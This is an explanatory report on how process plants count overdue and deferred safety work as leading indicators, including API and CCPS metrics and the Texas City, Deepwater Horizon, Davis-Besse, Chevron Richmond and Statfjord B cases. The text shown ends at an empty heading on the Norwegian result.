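# Overdue safety actions and deferred fixes as leading indicators at AI developers

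## What do process plants count when they count overdue safety work?

A safety action is a task that someone has judged necessary for safety and given to an owner with a due date. Refineries, chemical works and other plants that handle dangerous materials constantly produce these tasks, such as replacing a section of pipe at an inspector's request, updating a procedure that an audit found out of date, or giving a relief valve its periodic test. Many plants count the overdue tasks, and their managers treat the count as a leading indicator, a measure of how well the plant's protections are holding up that should worsen before an accident happens. Companies that build AI systems also test for dangers and repair weaknesses, but whether a similar count could help them depends first on what the plants are counting.

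### Process safety and injury rates

Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants. It mostly means keeping hazardous material inside its tanks, pipes and vessels, and engineers call a failure to do so a loss of primary containment. Slips, trips and falls belong to a separate subject, personal or occupational safety. *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), gives the example of a worker who falls off a ladder and misses work. The fall is not a process safety event just because the ladder stood on a process unit, but it is one if escaping chemicals caused it.

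Injury rates mostly reflect small, common accidents. A site can reduce these with handrails, better boots and tidier walkways, but such measures don't affect the thickness of a vessel wall. Large releases are rare, so a site's injury rate can fall for years while its relief valves seize up. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) says that nobody can tell from the lost-time injury rate, the frequency of injuries that keep people off work, whether a process safety problem is developing.

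After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that BP and the wider refining and chemical sectors typically followed personal-injury trends and had no effective system of indicators for process safety, according to its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022). The CSB asked the steelworkers' union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil and gas trade association, to write a standard for process safety indicators. In a slide presentation on the standard, API (2024) concedes that some companies had judged the health of their process safety systems by their occupational safety figures.

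### The four tiers

The standard is API's *Recommended Practice 754* (third edition, August 2021), which sorts indicators into four tiers, from lagging to leading. A lagging indicator counts harm or loss that has already happened. *The Use of Metrics in Process Safety Management (PSM) Facilities*, a 2016 fact sheet from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, compares lagging metrics to the rear-view mirror and leading metrics to the road ahead.

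Tiers 1 and 2 both count releases, with the more severe ones in Tier 1. A release belongs in Tier 1 if it kills a worker or keeps one off work, puts a member of the public in hospital, leads officials to order an evacuation, or causes a fire or explosion that costs the company $100,000 or more. A large enough release also belongs in Tier 1 regardless of its consequences. The size thresholds in CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), which CCPS and API wrote to match the standard, include 500 kilograms of flammable gas outdoors within an hour and 5 kilograms of the materials most poisonous to breathe. Tier 2 has lower thresholds, including a less serious injury, fire damage of $2,500 or more, and 50 kilograms of flammable gas. Companies multiply the number of events by 200,000 and divide by the hours worked, which gives roughly the number of events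 per year for every 100 full-time workers.

Tier 3 counts challenges to safety systems, where something went wrong and the plant's protections stopped it short of a Tier 2 release. Examples include a relief valve opening because pressure is too high, a reactor running hotter than its safe operating limit, and an inspection finding a pipe wall thinner than the acceptable minimum. These counts are hard to interpret because a plant that has just started asking for near-miss reports will usually get more of them, and CCPS treats that early rise as a good sign.

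Tier 4 measures management performance, that is, whether people do the routine work on which the protections depend. API gives ten examples and four of them concern lateness in one way or another:

- closure of process safety action items
- inspection of safety-critical equipment, such as pressure vessels, relief devices and emergency shutdown systems
- management of deficiencies in that equipment, meaning how promptly the plant fixes faults it knows about
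- completion of process hazard evaluations, the systematic studies of what could cause a fire, explosion or release in a given unit.

(Training completed on schedule is on the list too, though there the late item is a person's course and not a piece of equipment.)

Tier 4 is based on the Swiss cheese model, in which a plant has several layers of protection, each with holes, and an accident happens when a hazard finds a path through all of them. A relief valve that has missed its test may or may not be a hole, and the plant doesn't know until somebody tests it. CCPS acknowledges that the model oversimplifies. It also notes that no firm line separates Tier 3 from Tier 4, and the two can move in opposite directions. A thin pipe wall enters the Tier 3 count only when an inspector finds it, so a plant that falls behind on inspections may see its Tier 3 figures improve.

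API collects Tier 1 and Tier 2 indicators every year from refining and petrochemical companies, for public reporting and comparison across the industry. Conforming companies must also have Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators, but API lets each company define its own because it considers them too specific to one facility to compare, and it does not collect them. So API's annual survey has no industry-wide figure for overdue safety work, and two refineries that both report "action item closure" to their managers may be measuring different things.

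OSHA's fact sheet gives examples from plants in a voluntary programme for sites with strong safety records. Between them, the plants tracked overdue work orders, overdue hazard analyses, overdue maintenance on safety-critical equipment and open action items of every kind. Managers at one site met monthly to review the overdue items, decide which to finish first and identify projects that needed more people or money. Another site allowed temporary changes to equipment or procedures, each of which should have had an expiry date, but staff could not find the dates because they were not all in the same place. The site added a searchable field for them to its database and limited temporary changes to 180 days.

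### One recommendation, from inspection to closure

Suppose an inspector measures the wall of a pressure vessel, a closed steel drum that holds fluid at high pressure, and finds the metal is corroding faster than the plant expected. The wall is still thick enough to be safe, but she recommends a weld repair by 30 June. The plant enters the recommendation and the date in its inspection records, and the maintenance manager takes responsibility for the repair. The repair is now a safety action with an owner and part of the backlog, which is every safety action open at a given moment, whether or not it is overdue.

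API 510, API's inspection code for pressure vessels, governs what may happen next. *Overdue Equipment and Inspection Recommendations* (Reynolds, 2015) quoted the relevant passages from the code's tenth edition, which API had approved but not yet published.

In the simple case, a crew welds the vessel in May, the inspector measures the wall again, and the plant closes the action. This is a verified closure because someone other than the action's owner has checked the work against evidence. Plants can also close actions without this check. Under CCPS's definition, an action is past due only while it is open, so the maintenance manager can remove it from the count by marking it complete, even if the weld is bad.

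The action can also be removed without a repair. Under API 510, a pressure vessel engineer or inspection supervisor may change or delete an inspector's recommendation, provided the records show the reasoning, the date and the reviewer's name. Deletion is the right outcome if the first thickness reading was faulty.

A plant may also defer the work, for example when the repair needs a shutdown and the next one is in October. It can do so if it documents the new date, the inspector and the inspection supervisor agree, and the wall stays above its minimum thickness in the meantime.

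The recommendation becomes overdue, and adds one to the overdue count, only if the vessel is still running unrepaired on 1 July and the recommendation has not been deleted or given a new date. API does not permit this, so a plant that follows the code exactly always has an overdue count of zero for vessel repairs.

### Overdue or deferred

API 510 treats the inspections themselves in much the same way. An inspection is overdue if the vessel is in operation, the date in the inspection plan has passed and nobody has deferred the work through a documented process. To defer an inspection, a plant needs a written procedure based on risk, a corrective action plan, a new date, and the agreement of the inspector and a representative of the plant's management. If needed to justify running longer, the plant must also restrict how it operates the vessel or examine it by methods that don't require opening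 it. The plant must complete all of this before the original date passes.

A short deferral of an inspection needs only the approval of an inspector who has reviewed the equipment's history and the risk. It can last up to 10% of the normal interval or six months, whichever is less. That is six months for a vessel inspected every ten years and about ten weeks for one inspected every two years.

In the passages that Reynolds quotes, deferring an inspection requires a risk assessment, but deferring a repair requires only a documented change of date and the two signatures. This seems backwards, because inspectors recommend a repair only after they have found a problem. Reynolds recommends that plants assess the risk in both cases and have a senior site manager approve each deferral. He warns that if deferring becomes too easy, the list of deferrals will grow until the process is nearly equivalent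 to letting the work go overdue. API says deferral should be "the occasional exception not a frequent occurrence" but gives no figure.

Two plants might have identical vessels that were both due for inspection in March and are still uninspected in September. The first plant filed a deferral in February, moving the date to December, and the second did nothing. The first plant has no overdue inspections and the second has one, although the steel in both vessels has had the same six extra months to corrode.

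There is a decent argument for counting inspections with approved extensions separately from those that are simply overdue. Before approving an extension, someone has looked at the vessel's history, considered what might go wrong and signed off on the decision, and the plant may have lowered the pressure or checked the wall from outside. Counting both kinds together would give managers no credit for these steps and less reason to take them. But the argument holds only if the assessments are real, and the overdue count doesn't show whether they are. H2Tools, a hydrogen safety website, describes a plant that for three years reported over 99% of its inspection and maintenance tasks as on time, after leaving dozens of tasks with approved extensions out of the calculation.

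The remedy is to keep each action's first due date on file and count against that date as well. The original-date overdue count includes every action still open after its first due date, regardless of any later approvals, so it would include both vessels.

### The CCPS formulas

CCPS recommends several calculations for late work. For actions that come out of audits, incident investigations and hazard analyses it proposes

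$$\frac{\text{past-due action items}}{\text{action items currently due}} \times 100\%$$

where "past due" means open and past the assigned completion date, and "currently due" means having a due date no later than today. The second definition causes trouble if one reads it as covering open actions only. Nearly every open action with a due date up to today is already past due, and the ratio would sit close to 100% in any plant. The denominator must therefore include actions that fell due and that the plant has since closed, and then someone has to choose how far back to look. CCPS sets no period. The longer the period, the more closed actions there are to dilute the late ones.

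For hazard-analysis actions, CCPS also offers a version that divides overdue actions by all open actions. This percentage can fall without anyone finishing any work, for example when a new study adds a hundred recommendations that aren't due for a year.

For inspections the formula runs the other way, as a share completed on time:

$$\frac{\text{safety-critical inspections due in the period and completed on time}}{\text{safety-critical inspections due in the period}} \times 100\%$$

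Missed inspections carry forward into the next period. Say a plant has 40 inspections due in the first quarter and does 36 of them, for a score of 90%. In the second quarter it has 40 new ones and the 4 left over, and it completes all 44. Under CCPS's instructions for the calculation, the plant counts every inspection it completed during the period, which gives 100%. Under the formula, it counts only those it completed on time, which on a strict reading excludes the 4 late ones and gives 91%.

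None of these definitions specifies how to count actions with approved extensions. "Assigned completion date" could mean the first date or the latest one. CCPS's earlier *Process Safety Leading Indicators Industry Survey* (2013) asked companies about indicators that included the number of action items "past due and/or having approved extension". That wording explicitly includes extended items, but "and/or" lets a company count either kind or both.

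An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A plant has 200 open hazard-analysis actions. Over the past year, 150 actions reached their first due date. The plant closed 120 of these, managers gave 20 a later date that has not yet arrived, and 10 are late with no extension.

| What the plant counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Past due, as a share of open actions | 10 ÷ 200 | 5% |
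| Past due, as a share of actions currently due over the year | 10 ÷ 130 | 8% |
| Past due or extended, as a share of open actions | 30 ÷ 200 | 15% |
| Open after the original date, as a share of actions first due in the year | 30 ÷ 150 | 20% |

The second row has 130 because the 20 extended actions have new dates and are no longer "currently due". An extension therefore reduces both the numerator and the denominator of that fraction.

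Another CCPS formula, which extensions don't affect, divides the time a plant spends in production with safety-critical equipment in a failed state by its total time in production. If a shutdown valve fails its test in March and the plant runs with it until October, those months count, whatever the due date on the repair order. But time counts only after an inspection or a breakdown reveals the fault, so a plant can keep this figure low by not inspecting its equipment.

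By 2013, 41 of the 43 companies that replied to the survey used leading indicators of some kind. The two most common were counts of past-due or extended actions from audits (34 companies) and from hazard analyses (33), followed by on-time inspection of safety-critical equipment (31). Seven companies measured the time they ran with failed safety equipment. When CCPS asked which indicators had been most effective, follow-up on actions was among the top areas, but CCPS did not compare the companies' opinions with their accident records.

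## What did the overdue counts show before the Texas City explosion?

BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, was tracking overdue safety work before it exploded in 2005. Its process safety staff monitored whether safety actions were closed, equipment was inspected and relief valves were tested, much like the measures API later put in Tier 4. Auditors from BP's other sites checked the backlog in 2001 and 2004. The figures got worse before the accident, and investigators later established in detail what failed that day, so one can check whether the overdue work was related to those failures.

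### The explosion

On the morning of 23 March 2005, operators restarted the isomerisation unit, which makes high-octane ingredients for petrol, after a maintenance shutdown. They pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for more than three hours without draining any, contrary to the startup procedure. The tower's level transmitter, which shows the control room the depth of liquid, was miscalibrated. At 1:04 p.m. it showed about 2.4 metres when the true depth was 48. The tower overflowed into a pipe, the pressure opened three relief valves, and for six minutes liquid poured into a blowdown drum, a vessel for emergency discharges. The drum was too small, and its 34-metre stack opened to the air instead of leading to a flare to burn the vapour. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people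 and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). All 15 were contractors in or near office trailers that BP had placed as close as 37 metres from the drum.

### Late work from 2001 to 2003

The 2001 auditors found that 9% of all recommendations made in hazard analyses since OSHA began requiring them were still open. Some dated from the refinery's first analyses in 1993. Of the open items, 15% were past due. The auditors also found that people were slow to close actions from incident investigations.

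How bad the overdue count looks depends on the denominator. Fifteen per cent of 9% is about 1.4%, so a manager could truthfully have reported that only one in 74 of the refinery's hazard-analysis recommendations was late. The items from 1993 are more worrying than either percentage. After eight years, each was either past due or had a due date still in the future, presumably because someone had moved it. The CSB does not say how many were of each kind, which only a count against original due dates would have shown.

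In 2002 a new director took over BP's Houston-area sites, judged the Texas City refinery's equipment to be "in complete decline" and ordered a study. In August the study team reported that many inspections were overdue and that the refinery had known reliability problems, including with its instruments. The team counted more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001 and was seriously concerned about the potential for a major accident. It also rated the site's personal safety as excellent. A follow-up report traced the problems to a 41% fall in maintenance spending between 1992 and 1999.

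In 2002 the refinery closed 95% of its process safety actions, more than its 2004 target of 90%. The closure rate covered only tasks that someone had recorded as actions, so it could stay high and make 2002 look like a good year while inspections ran late and pipes leaked.

In September 2003 another team of auditors checked the site against BP's company-wide rules on health, safety and the environment. They found that managers let actions become overdue and stay overdue "without intervention". They told the site's leaders to stop accepting overdue actions and overdue critical inspections. They also thought managers were spending whatever money they had instead of asking for what the risks required. The director was disappointed because many of the findings had come up before. BP responded in 2004 with a programme that dealt mostly with workers' behaviour and personal safety.

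One of that year's late inspections was of the outlet piping of a furnace in another unit. An inspector had recommended it in 2003, but nobody did it. Towards the end of a maintenance shutdown, staff found that the pipe was thinning, but they restarted the unit without repairing the pipe. It ruptured in March 2004, and the fire did $30 million of damage. BP's own investigators, who included the refinery's maintenance manager, concluded that the company had created an environment where people "justify putting off repairs to the future".

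The overdue recommendation on the furnace pipe is the clearest example in the record of what a leading indicator is meant to catch, because it was open before the equipment failed. But a plain count of overdue items would have given it the same weight as an out-of-date procedure, and would not have shown managers that it could start a fire.

### The figures for 2004

The auditors came back in March 2004 and found that 20% of open process safety actions were overdue. They also reported that the refinery had no calculations showing that many of its relief valves were the right size, a gap it had known about for roughly ten years. People were still making changes to the plant before closing the related safety actions. The process safety staff's own figures for the year were also poor.

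| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closure rate for process safety actions (2004 target: 90%) | 2002 | 95% |
| Closure rate for process safety actions | 2004 | 79% |
| Process safety actions completed | Second quarter of 2004 | 63% |
| Incident-investigation actions closed, whole refinery | End of 2004 | 33% |
| Incident-investigation actions closed, isomerisation unit | End of 2004 | 31% |
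| Milestones met in the process safety business plan | 2004 | 40% |

The percentages are hard to compare. The auditors' 15% in 2001 covered items from hazard analyses, while their 20% in 2004 covered process safety actions generally, so some of the rise may come from a change in what they counted. The CSB doesn't give the formulas for the closure rates. The 63% and the 79% are consistent if the refinery averaged about 84% in the other three quarters, with similar numbers of actions due in each, but they could also have been calculated differently. The fall from 95% to 79% is the most reliable of these trends because both numbers seem to come from the same series.

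The 33% is the most damning figure because it covers actions the refinery had decided on after its own accidents and near misses. Two-thirds of them were still unfinished at the end of the year.

The isomerisation unit's figure of 31% was close to the refinery's overall figure, so it gave managers no reason to look harder at the unit that later exploded. The auditors' findings in 2001 and 2004 didn't either, because they never mentioned the unit specifically. At best, the figures were a warning about the whole site.

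Leaks increased as the closure rate fell. Hazardous material escaped from equipment 399 times in 2002 and 607 times in 2004, a 52% increase. This is what one would expect if late safety work leads to releases, but the evidence covers only one refinery over two years, in which spending, managers and the organisation chart all changed. Better reporting could account for some of the rise, though that seems unlikely because, according to the site's own business plan for 2005, staff were not reporting every incident for "fear of consequences".

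### The bonus formula

The refinery's process safety manager said the closure rate had been falling since 2003 because BP took it out of the bonus formula that year. In 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus plan was the recordable injury rate, which made up 10% of the bonus. Cost measures made up 50%.

People seem to have finished safety work when it affected their pay and put it off when it didn't. Consultants from the Telos Group, whom the refinery hired to study its safety culture in late 2004, heard similar accounts that injuries counted against managers straight away, whereas the damage from spending less on maintenance might come later, "on someone else's watch".

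But the bonus may also have inflated the 95%. Employees paid for closing actions had a reason to mark them complete before the work was finished, or to ask for later dates. If this happened often, some of the drop to 79% came from the rate becoming more accurate. Nobody seems to have checked closed actions against evidence in both periods, so it's unclear how much of the fall was real. The bonus is also only one manager's explanation for the drop, and BP was cutting budgets and reorganising the site at the time. If he was right, the closure rate partly depended on how much BP paid for closure, and a manager comparing 2002 with 2004 would need to know that.

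### Who saw the figures

BP's managers had these figures before the explosion. In September 2004 the process safety manager gave the 63% figure to the head of the refinery. BP's refining leaders also received it that month, in a presentation that put Texas City in the high-risk category. In February 2005 the refinery's managers presented the poor closure rate and the site's three deaths in 2004 to two of BP's vice presidents for refining, who had come to Houston.

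In March 2005, before the explosion, the refinery's operations manager told a BP refining executive that closure of action items in the last quarter of 2004 was a concern. The refinery then added closure of process safety actions to its 1,000 Day Goals. Since autumn 2003, these site targets had included closure of health, safety and environmental actions, but had no separate target for process safety. The explosion happened before the refinery had reported any results for the new goal.

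Meanwhile the injury rate was improving. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". BP's vice president for health and safety in refining said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injuries were down. The site's safety plan, dated 15 March, warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

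Executives had two conflicting measures, and they believed the one in their performance contracts. After 2003, managers lost no pay for missing the 90% closure target. BP had at least six months' warning from the overdue counts, or eighteen months counting from the 2003 audit, and used the time mainly to work on rule-following and personal safety.

### Work orders closed without the work

In October 2002, the refinery began using a computer system that created and tracked work orders and scheduled routine maintenance. The refinery's procedure for closing an order did not include checking that the work had been done, and maintenance staff told the CSB that they had the authority to close orders with the work unfinished. Technicians also had no effective way to record what they had repaired or what still needed doing, and the system produced no reports on instruments that kept breaking.

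Such a system can show no overdue repairs even when much of a plant's equipment is broken. The CSB doesn't estimate how many work orders staff closed this way, so nobody can correct the figures. Its finding may not apply to the 79% closure rate, because that rate covers process safety actions, which were recorded separately from work orders. If staff closed those actions in the same way, the true rate was lower than 79%.

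The Telos consultants surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112 people and warned of a "check the box" mentality, in which people forgot about a risk once they had ticked it off. The CSB found that several instances outside maintenance had occurred before the explosion. Staff had ticked off critical steps in the startup procedure without doing them, and had marked an outdated version of that procedure as current. A count based on ticked boxes would have recorded all of these tasks as complete.

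### Late work that contributed to the explosion

Some of the unfinished work was directly relevant to the March 2005 explosion. For example, the refinery should have completed an engineering study of the isomerisation unit's relief valves and the pipes leading from them before the unit's first hazard analysis in 1993. In September 2002, engineers on a project to reduce emissions discovered that the study did not exist. Budget cuts had pushed it back to the end of 2004. The project team had the option of making the blowdown drum part of a flare system, but did not choose it because there was no up-to-date study to base it on.

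The refinery still had not finished the study when the tower overflowed. The study was about twelve weeks past its latest planned date and about twelve years past its original one. Either way, it counts as one overdue item. Finishing it on time might not have led to a flare, because cost was also an obstacle. Earlier in 2002, a refinery manager had turned down a chance to connect the unit to a new flare line, which let BP use a smaller pipe and save $150,000. Managers also narrowed the emissions project after its projected cost rose from $6 million to $89 million.

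The trailers are a more awkward case for the count. In September 2004 staff filled in a form to place a double-wide trailer near the isomerisation unit. The refinery's checklist called for a further analysis because the trailer would stand within 107 metres of a process unit, but nobody on the team was trained to do it, and they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. The refinery's rules barred the change until all its safety actions were closed. Contractors moved in that November anyway, and two actions were still pending when the unit exploded. The unit's superintendent had never approved the change.

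In early 2005 BP put nine more trailers in the same area without filling in the form. Without the form there was no analysis, so these trailers added no actions to the backlog, while the first trailer, which went through half the process, had added two. The CSB does not say what those two actions were, so it is unclear whether closing them would have moved anyone out of danger.

Before starting the unit, managers had identified malfunctions in the tower's level transmitter, its sight glass (a window for checking the level by eye) and a pressure control valve, and did not repair them. The valve did not directly contribute to the overfilling, but BP's procedures did not allow a startup with it out of order. A count of known defects at restart would have included these faults, but an overdue count would have included them only if somebody had set a repair date and that date had passed.

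### What a perfect count would have missed

Even if the refinery had kept honest records and closed every action on time, it would have started the tower that morning without working level instruments, unless someone had decided beforehand that those instruments were critical.

The 1993 hazard analysis listed the tower's level instruments as a safeguard against overfilling. A separate safety review of the relief system relied on the level transmitter and alarm to conclude that overfilling was not a credible scenario. But the refinery did not include these instruments on its list of critical ones, and they got little maintenance. The CSB found no record of any work on the transmitter in the five years before the explosion. A measure of on-time inspections for safety-critical equipment would have left the transmitter out, so its lack of maintenance would not have lowered the rate.

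The hazard analyses had a similar gap. Teams analysed the unit in 1993, 1998 and 2003, and none of them identified that an overfilled tower could send liquid through the relief valves, into the drum and out of the stack. They recommended no extra safeguards for the drum. Overdue counts include only actions that someone has recommended, so the refinery could have closed every hazard-analysis action and still had the same accident.

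Even completed tests could mislead. The blowdown drum had a high-level alarm, and technicians often tested such alarms by pushing the float up with a rod. This set off the alarm whether or not the float still floated, and the drum's float was damaged. The test would have gone into the records as done and passed, but during the accident the alarm stayed silent. (The CSB doesn't think this alarm would have prevented the release, but it might have given some people time to get away.)

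Unreported incidents also kept the backlog small. Flammable material had escaped from the unit's blowdown stack eight times in earlier years. Three of these releases were missing from all of BP's databases, and staff investigated only two as safety incidents. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the transmitter's range, and operators had not reported it. If BP had investigated these events, it would have had more safety actions and quite possibly more overdue ones.

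### BP's other US refineries

After two more serious incidents at Texas City in July and August 2005, the CSB urged BP to appoint an independent panel to examine safety at all its US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chair, James Baker, found significant problems with process safety culture at all five refineries, though some were much better than others. BP had often corrected deficiencies promptly, but it had failed to finish correcting some that were identified in hazard analyses, audits, inspections or incident investigations. Auditors kept making the same findings, and the panel thought this was especially apparent with overdue inspection and testing of equipment.

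Overdue work therefore did not set Texas City apart within BP, and the panel's findings do not show how often a plant with a comparable backlog avoids a major accident. The panel was not trying to answer that. Its charter barred it from duplicating the CSB's search for the causes of the explosion, and it assessed the refineries against best practice in 2006, after the accident.

The panel's findings help to explain why the figures had so little effect higher up. From 2001 to 2003 BP increased its monitoring of action closure and overdue inspections. But staff combined the refineries' data as reports moved up the company, so the division that ran refining and marketing received no separate figures for each refinery. In a hypothetical group where four refineries each close 93% of their actions and a fifth closes 79%, with equal numbers due at each, the average is 90.2%, so the group meets a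 90% target despite the shortfall at the fifth refinery.

Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because refining executives saw Texas City's own closure rate in the months before the explosion. The panel concluded that BP's executive management either did not receive refinery-specific warnings or did not respond to them effectively. BP tracked some process safety measures, but the panel thought the company had apparently either missed or rejected the warning in them.

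## Do backlogs of safety work predict accidents?

The Texas City refinery's figures for late safety work worsened before it exploded, but BP's other US refineries also had overdue inspections and did not explode. One case can show that overdue work sometimes precedes an accident, but finding out how often requires comparing many plants, including those that had no accident. Investigators have described many accidents at places with unfinished safety work, often in great detail, but the statistical comparisons are much cruder.

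### Overdue, deferred and refused work

The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP leased from Transocean, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing the worst offshore oil spill in US history (Coles, 2011). An audit the previous September had found 390 overdue maintenance jobs totaling 3,545 hours of work, a backlog it described as "excessive", according to testimony reported by the Los Angeles Times (2010). The jobs were more than a month late, and some were on the blowout preventer, the device on top of the well that should have sealed it (Claims Journal, 2010). The audit is attached to the U.S. Coast Guard's (2011) investigation report.

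The 390 jobs were clearly overdue, and any count would have included them, but it is harder to connect them to the explosion. BP's own investigators blamed a bad cement job, a failed barrier at the bottom of the well, a pressure test that workers wrongly accepted, and failures in well control and in the blowout preventer, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *BP Inquiry Says Multiple Failures Caused Explosion* (2010). The crew could have finished all 390 jobs and still had bad cement. The most likely link is the blowout preventer. The Miami Herald (2010) reported that, according to BP's report, Transocean's testing records showed signs of "an ineffective maintenance management system". But BP and Transocean were blaming each other at the time, and BP's lawyer brought up the 390 jobs at the hearing.

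Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio, postponed an inspection with its regulator's consent. In August 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a bulletin about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. NRC records include a draft order for Davis-Besse to shut down by 31 December and inspect its nozzles. The owner, FirstEnergy, replied that the plant could run safely until it refuelled at the end of March. The NRC shelved the order and let the plant run until 16 February 2002, according to an account published by the anti-nuclear campaign group NIRS.

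On 7 March, during that shutdown, FirstEnergy discovered a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel of the reactor head. GAO (2004), the audit office of the US Congress, called it the most serious safety issue in the country's commercial nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The cavity was almost certainly already there in December, so the delay probably kept a damaged reactor running for longer rather than causing the damage.

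ENR reported that the NRC's Inspector General said NRC staff had allowed the delay of about six weeks largely because they worried about the cost to FirstEnergy. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), called it a "slight delay" and rejected most of the Inspector General's findings as unfair. Either way, Davis-Besse had no overdue inspection on 1 January 2002. Even a count based on original due dates might have missed the delay, because the December date appeared only in an order that the NRC never issued.

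In August 2012, a pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and leaked light gas oil, which formed a vapour cloud and ignited. The fire endangered 19 employees, and 15,000 people sought medical attention, according to AIHA's *CSB Drafts Recommendations to Improve Refinery Safety*. The pipe dated from 1976 and was made of carbon steel, which corrodes easily when it carries hydrocarbons containing sulphur. Chevron staff who understood this corrosion had recommended more inspection or a better metal at least six times, in 2002, 2006, 2007, 2009 and twice in 2011, according to ISHN's *CSB*, but managers refused the work.

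The Chemical Safety Board (2017) found that Chevron managers in charge of maintenance shutdowns had repeatedly denied recommendations to upgrade piping, and that the people who made the recommendations could not appeal to anyone more senior. A refused recommendation has no due date, so it never becomes overdue. The board also found that Chevron's technical specialists had advised its refineries to inspect every component of the piping most at risk, but that the company had no formal process for making sure each refinery did so. Such advice doesn't enter a backlog either until someone turns it into a safety action.

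After the fire, the CSB asked Chevron to report the completion status of certain safety recommendations to its regulators (Chemical Safety Board, 2016). The regulators could then see which work was late, but they would see which recommendations Chevron had refused only if it listed those too.

A smaller case from Norway has the clearest link between the late work and the failure. In 2022 gas leaked from two corroded pipes on Statfjord B, a North Sea platform operated by Equinor. Investigators thought both pipes had probably corroded through beforehand, and they considered the failure to do maintenance critical, according to Offshore's *Equinor given order from PSA for North Sea Statfjord gas leaks*. Reports of the need for repair went back to 2019, but the company had moved the deadline, as Havtil's *Risikonivå* notes. (Havtil is the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, which regulates safety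 on the country's oil and gas installations.)

| Case | Unfinished work | Status | Would an overdue count include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 390 maintenance jobs | Overdue | Yes |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Inspection of the reactor head nozzles | Deferred with the regulator's consent | No |
| Chevron Richmond, 2012 | More inspection or better metal for one pipe | Refused | No |
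| Statfjord B, 2022 | Repair of corroded pipes | Deferred by the company | Not until the new deadline passed |

In the three cases that an overdue count would have missed, the unfinished work concerned the part that turned out to be damaged. The count would have caught one other case, but the link to the unfinished work there is uncertain.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once one knows how something ended, that people should have seen it coming. Accident investigators are exposed to it because they work backwards from the burst pipe. At Richmond they found six recommendations about that pipe. They had much less reason to list the recommendations that managers had refused for pipes that are still intact. A refinery has many pipes, and a manager deciding on one of the six recommendations in 2007 did not know which pipe would burst.

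Documents written before an accident reduce the problem of hindsight, because nobody could have made up their concerns afterwards. The Deepwater Horizon audit called the late work excessive seven months before the explosion, and NRC staff drafted their order before anyone knew about the cavity. But we know about these documents because something went wrong. Auditors may also have called late work excessive on dozens of rigs that drilled their wells without trouble.

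UK figures suggest that the Deepwater Horizon's backlog of late maintenance may not have been unusual, even compared with installations that had no such disaster. The average UK offshore installation had a backlog of 8,900 hours of safety-critical maintenance in 2014, according to industry figures in Offshore Engineer's *Tackling the backlog*, two and a half times the Deepwater Horizon's 3,545 hours. The comparison is rough, because the UK figure covers only safety-critical equipment but includes repairs and approved deferrals, while the rig's figure covers planned maintenance of all kinds. For planned maintenance alone, the UK average was 2,200 hours.

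### Norway's survey of offshore risk

The best comparison of many facilities comes from RNNP, Havtil's annual survey of risk in the Norwegian oil and gas industry. For the 2024 edition, SINTEF and Safetec tested whether facilities with more unfinished repairs had more incidents. They used data from 2015 to 2023 on permanent offshore facilities and onshore plants, excluding mobile rigs.

They measured the total hours of repair work that a facility had identified but not carried out by 31 December, including repairs with no bearing on safety. They compared this total with hydrocarbon leaks, serious injuries, lifting incidents, dropped objects and staff's answers to a questionnaire. Major accidents were too rare to use. Offshore, no leak ignited during the period, and there were too few cases of damage to structures or pipelines for a statistical analysis.

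The researchers looked for correlations and sorted the offshore facilities by whether their total of unfinished repairs was rising. Two people independently judged each facility's graph for 2019 to 2023, and the team checked their judgements against moving averages. Of the 60 facilities with enough data, 24 had a rising total and 36 did not.

Facilities with a large or rising total had more incidents than expected. Havtil's English summary gives the direction of this result but not its size or the kinds of incident behind it. Fixed facilities reported 296 dropped objects and 102 lifting incidents in 2024, while the whole Norwegian shelf had only five hydrocarbon leaks above 0.1 kilograms per second. If the correlation comes mostly from dropped objects, it is weak evidence about the risk of explosions.

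In the main report's 2023 questionnaire results, covering 56 facilities, the correlation between hours of unfinished repairs and agreement that poor maintenance had made safety worse was 0.65. The hours therefore accounted for 42% of the variation in the facilities' average answers. With all years pooled, the correlation was only 0.29. Staff at facilities with a rising total of unfinished repair hours gave an average answer of 3.52 on a five-point scale, where 5 meant full agreement, against 3.04 elsewhere. They were also more negative on 30 of the survey's 40 safety questions, so some of the difference may be general discontent, though the gap was widest on maintenance. The results suggest that the hours reflect something workers can see, but they don't show that the workers are right about the danger.

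The study measured all unfinished repairs, few of which are overdue. In 2023 the permanent offshore facilities had about 2.4 million hours of unfinished repairs, of which only 50,000, or 2%, were past their deadline. Onshore the share was 3.5%. Offshore, overdue hours had fallen for four years while total hours had risen for three. Tracking only overdue repairs would have suggested improvement while the measure linked to more incidents got worse. So little is overdue partly because companies reschedule the work. A 2018 inspection of two facilities found that the original deadline had changed for about 50% of repair requests and orders at one and 65% at the other.

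### Other explanations for the Norwegian result

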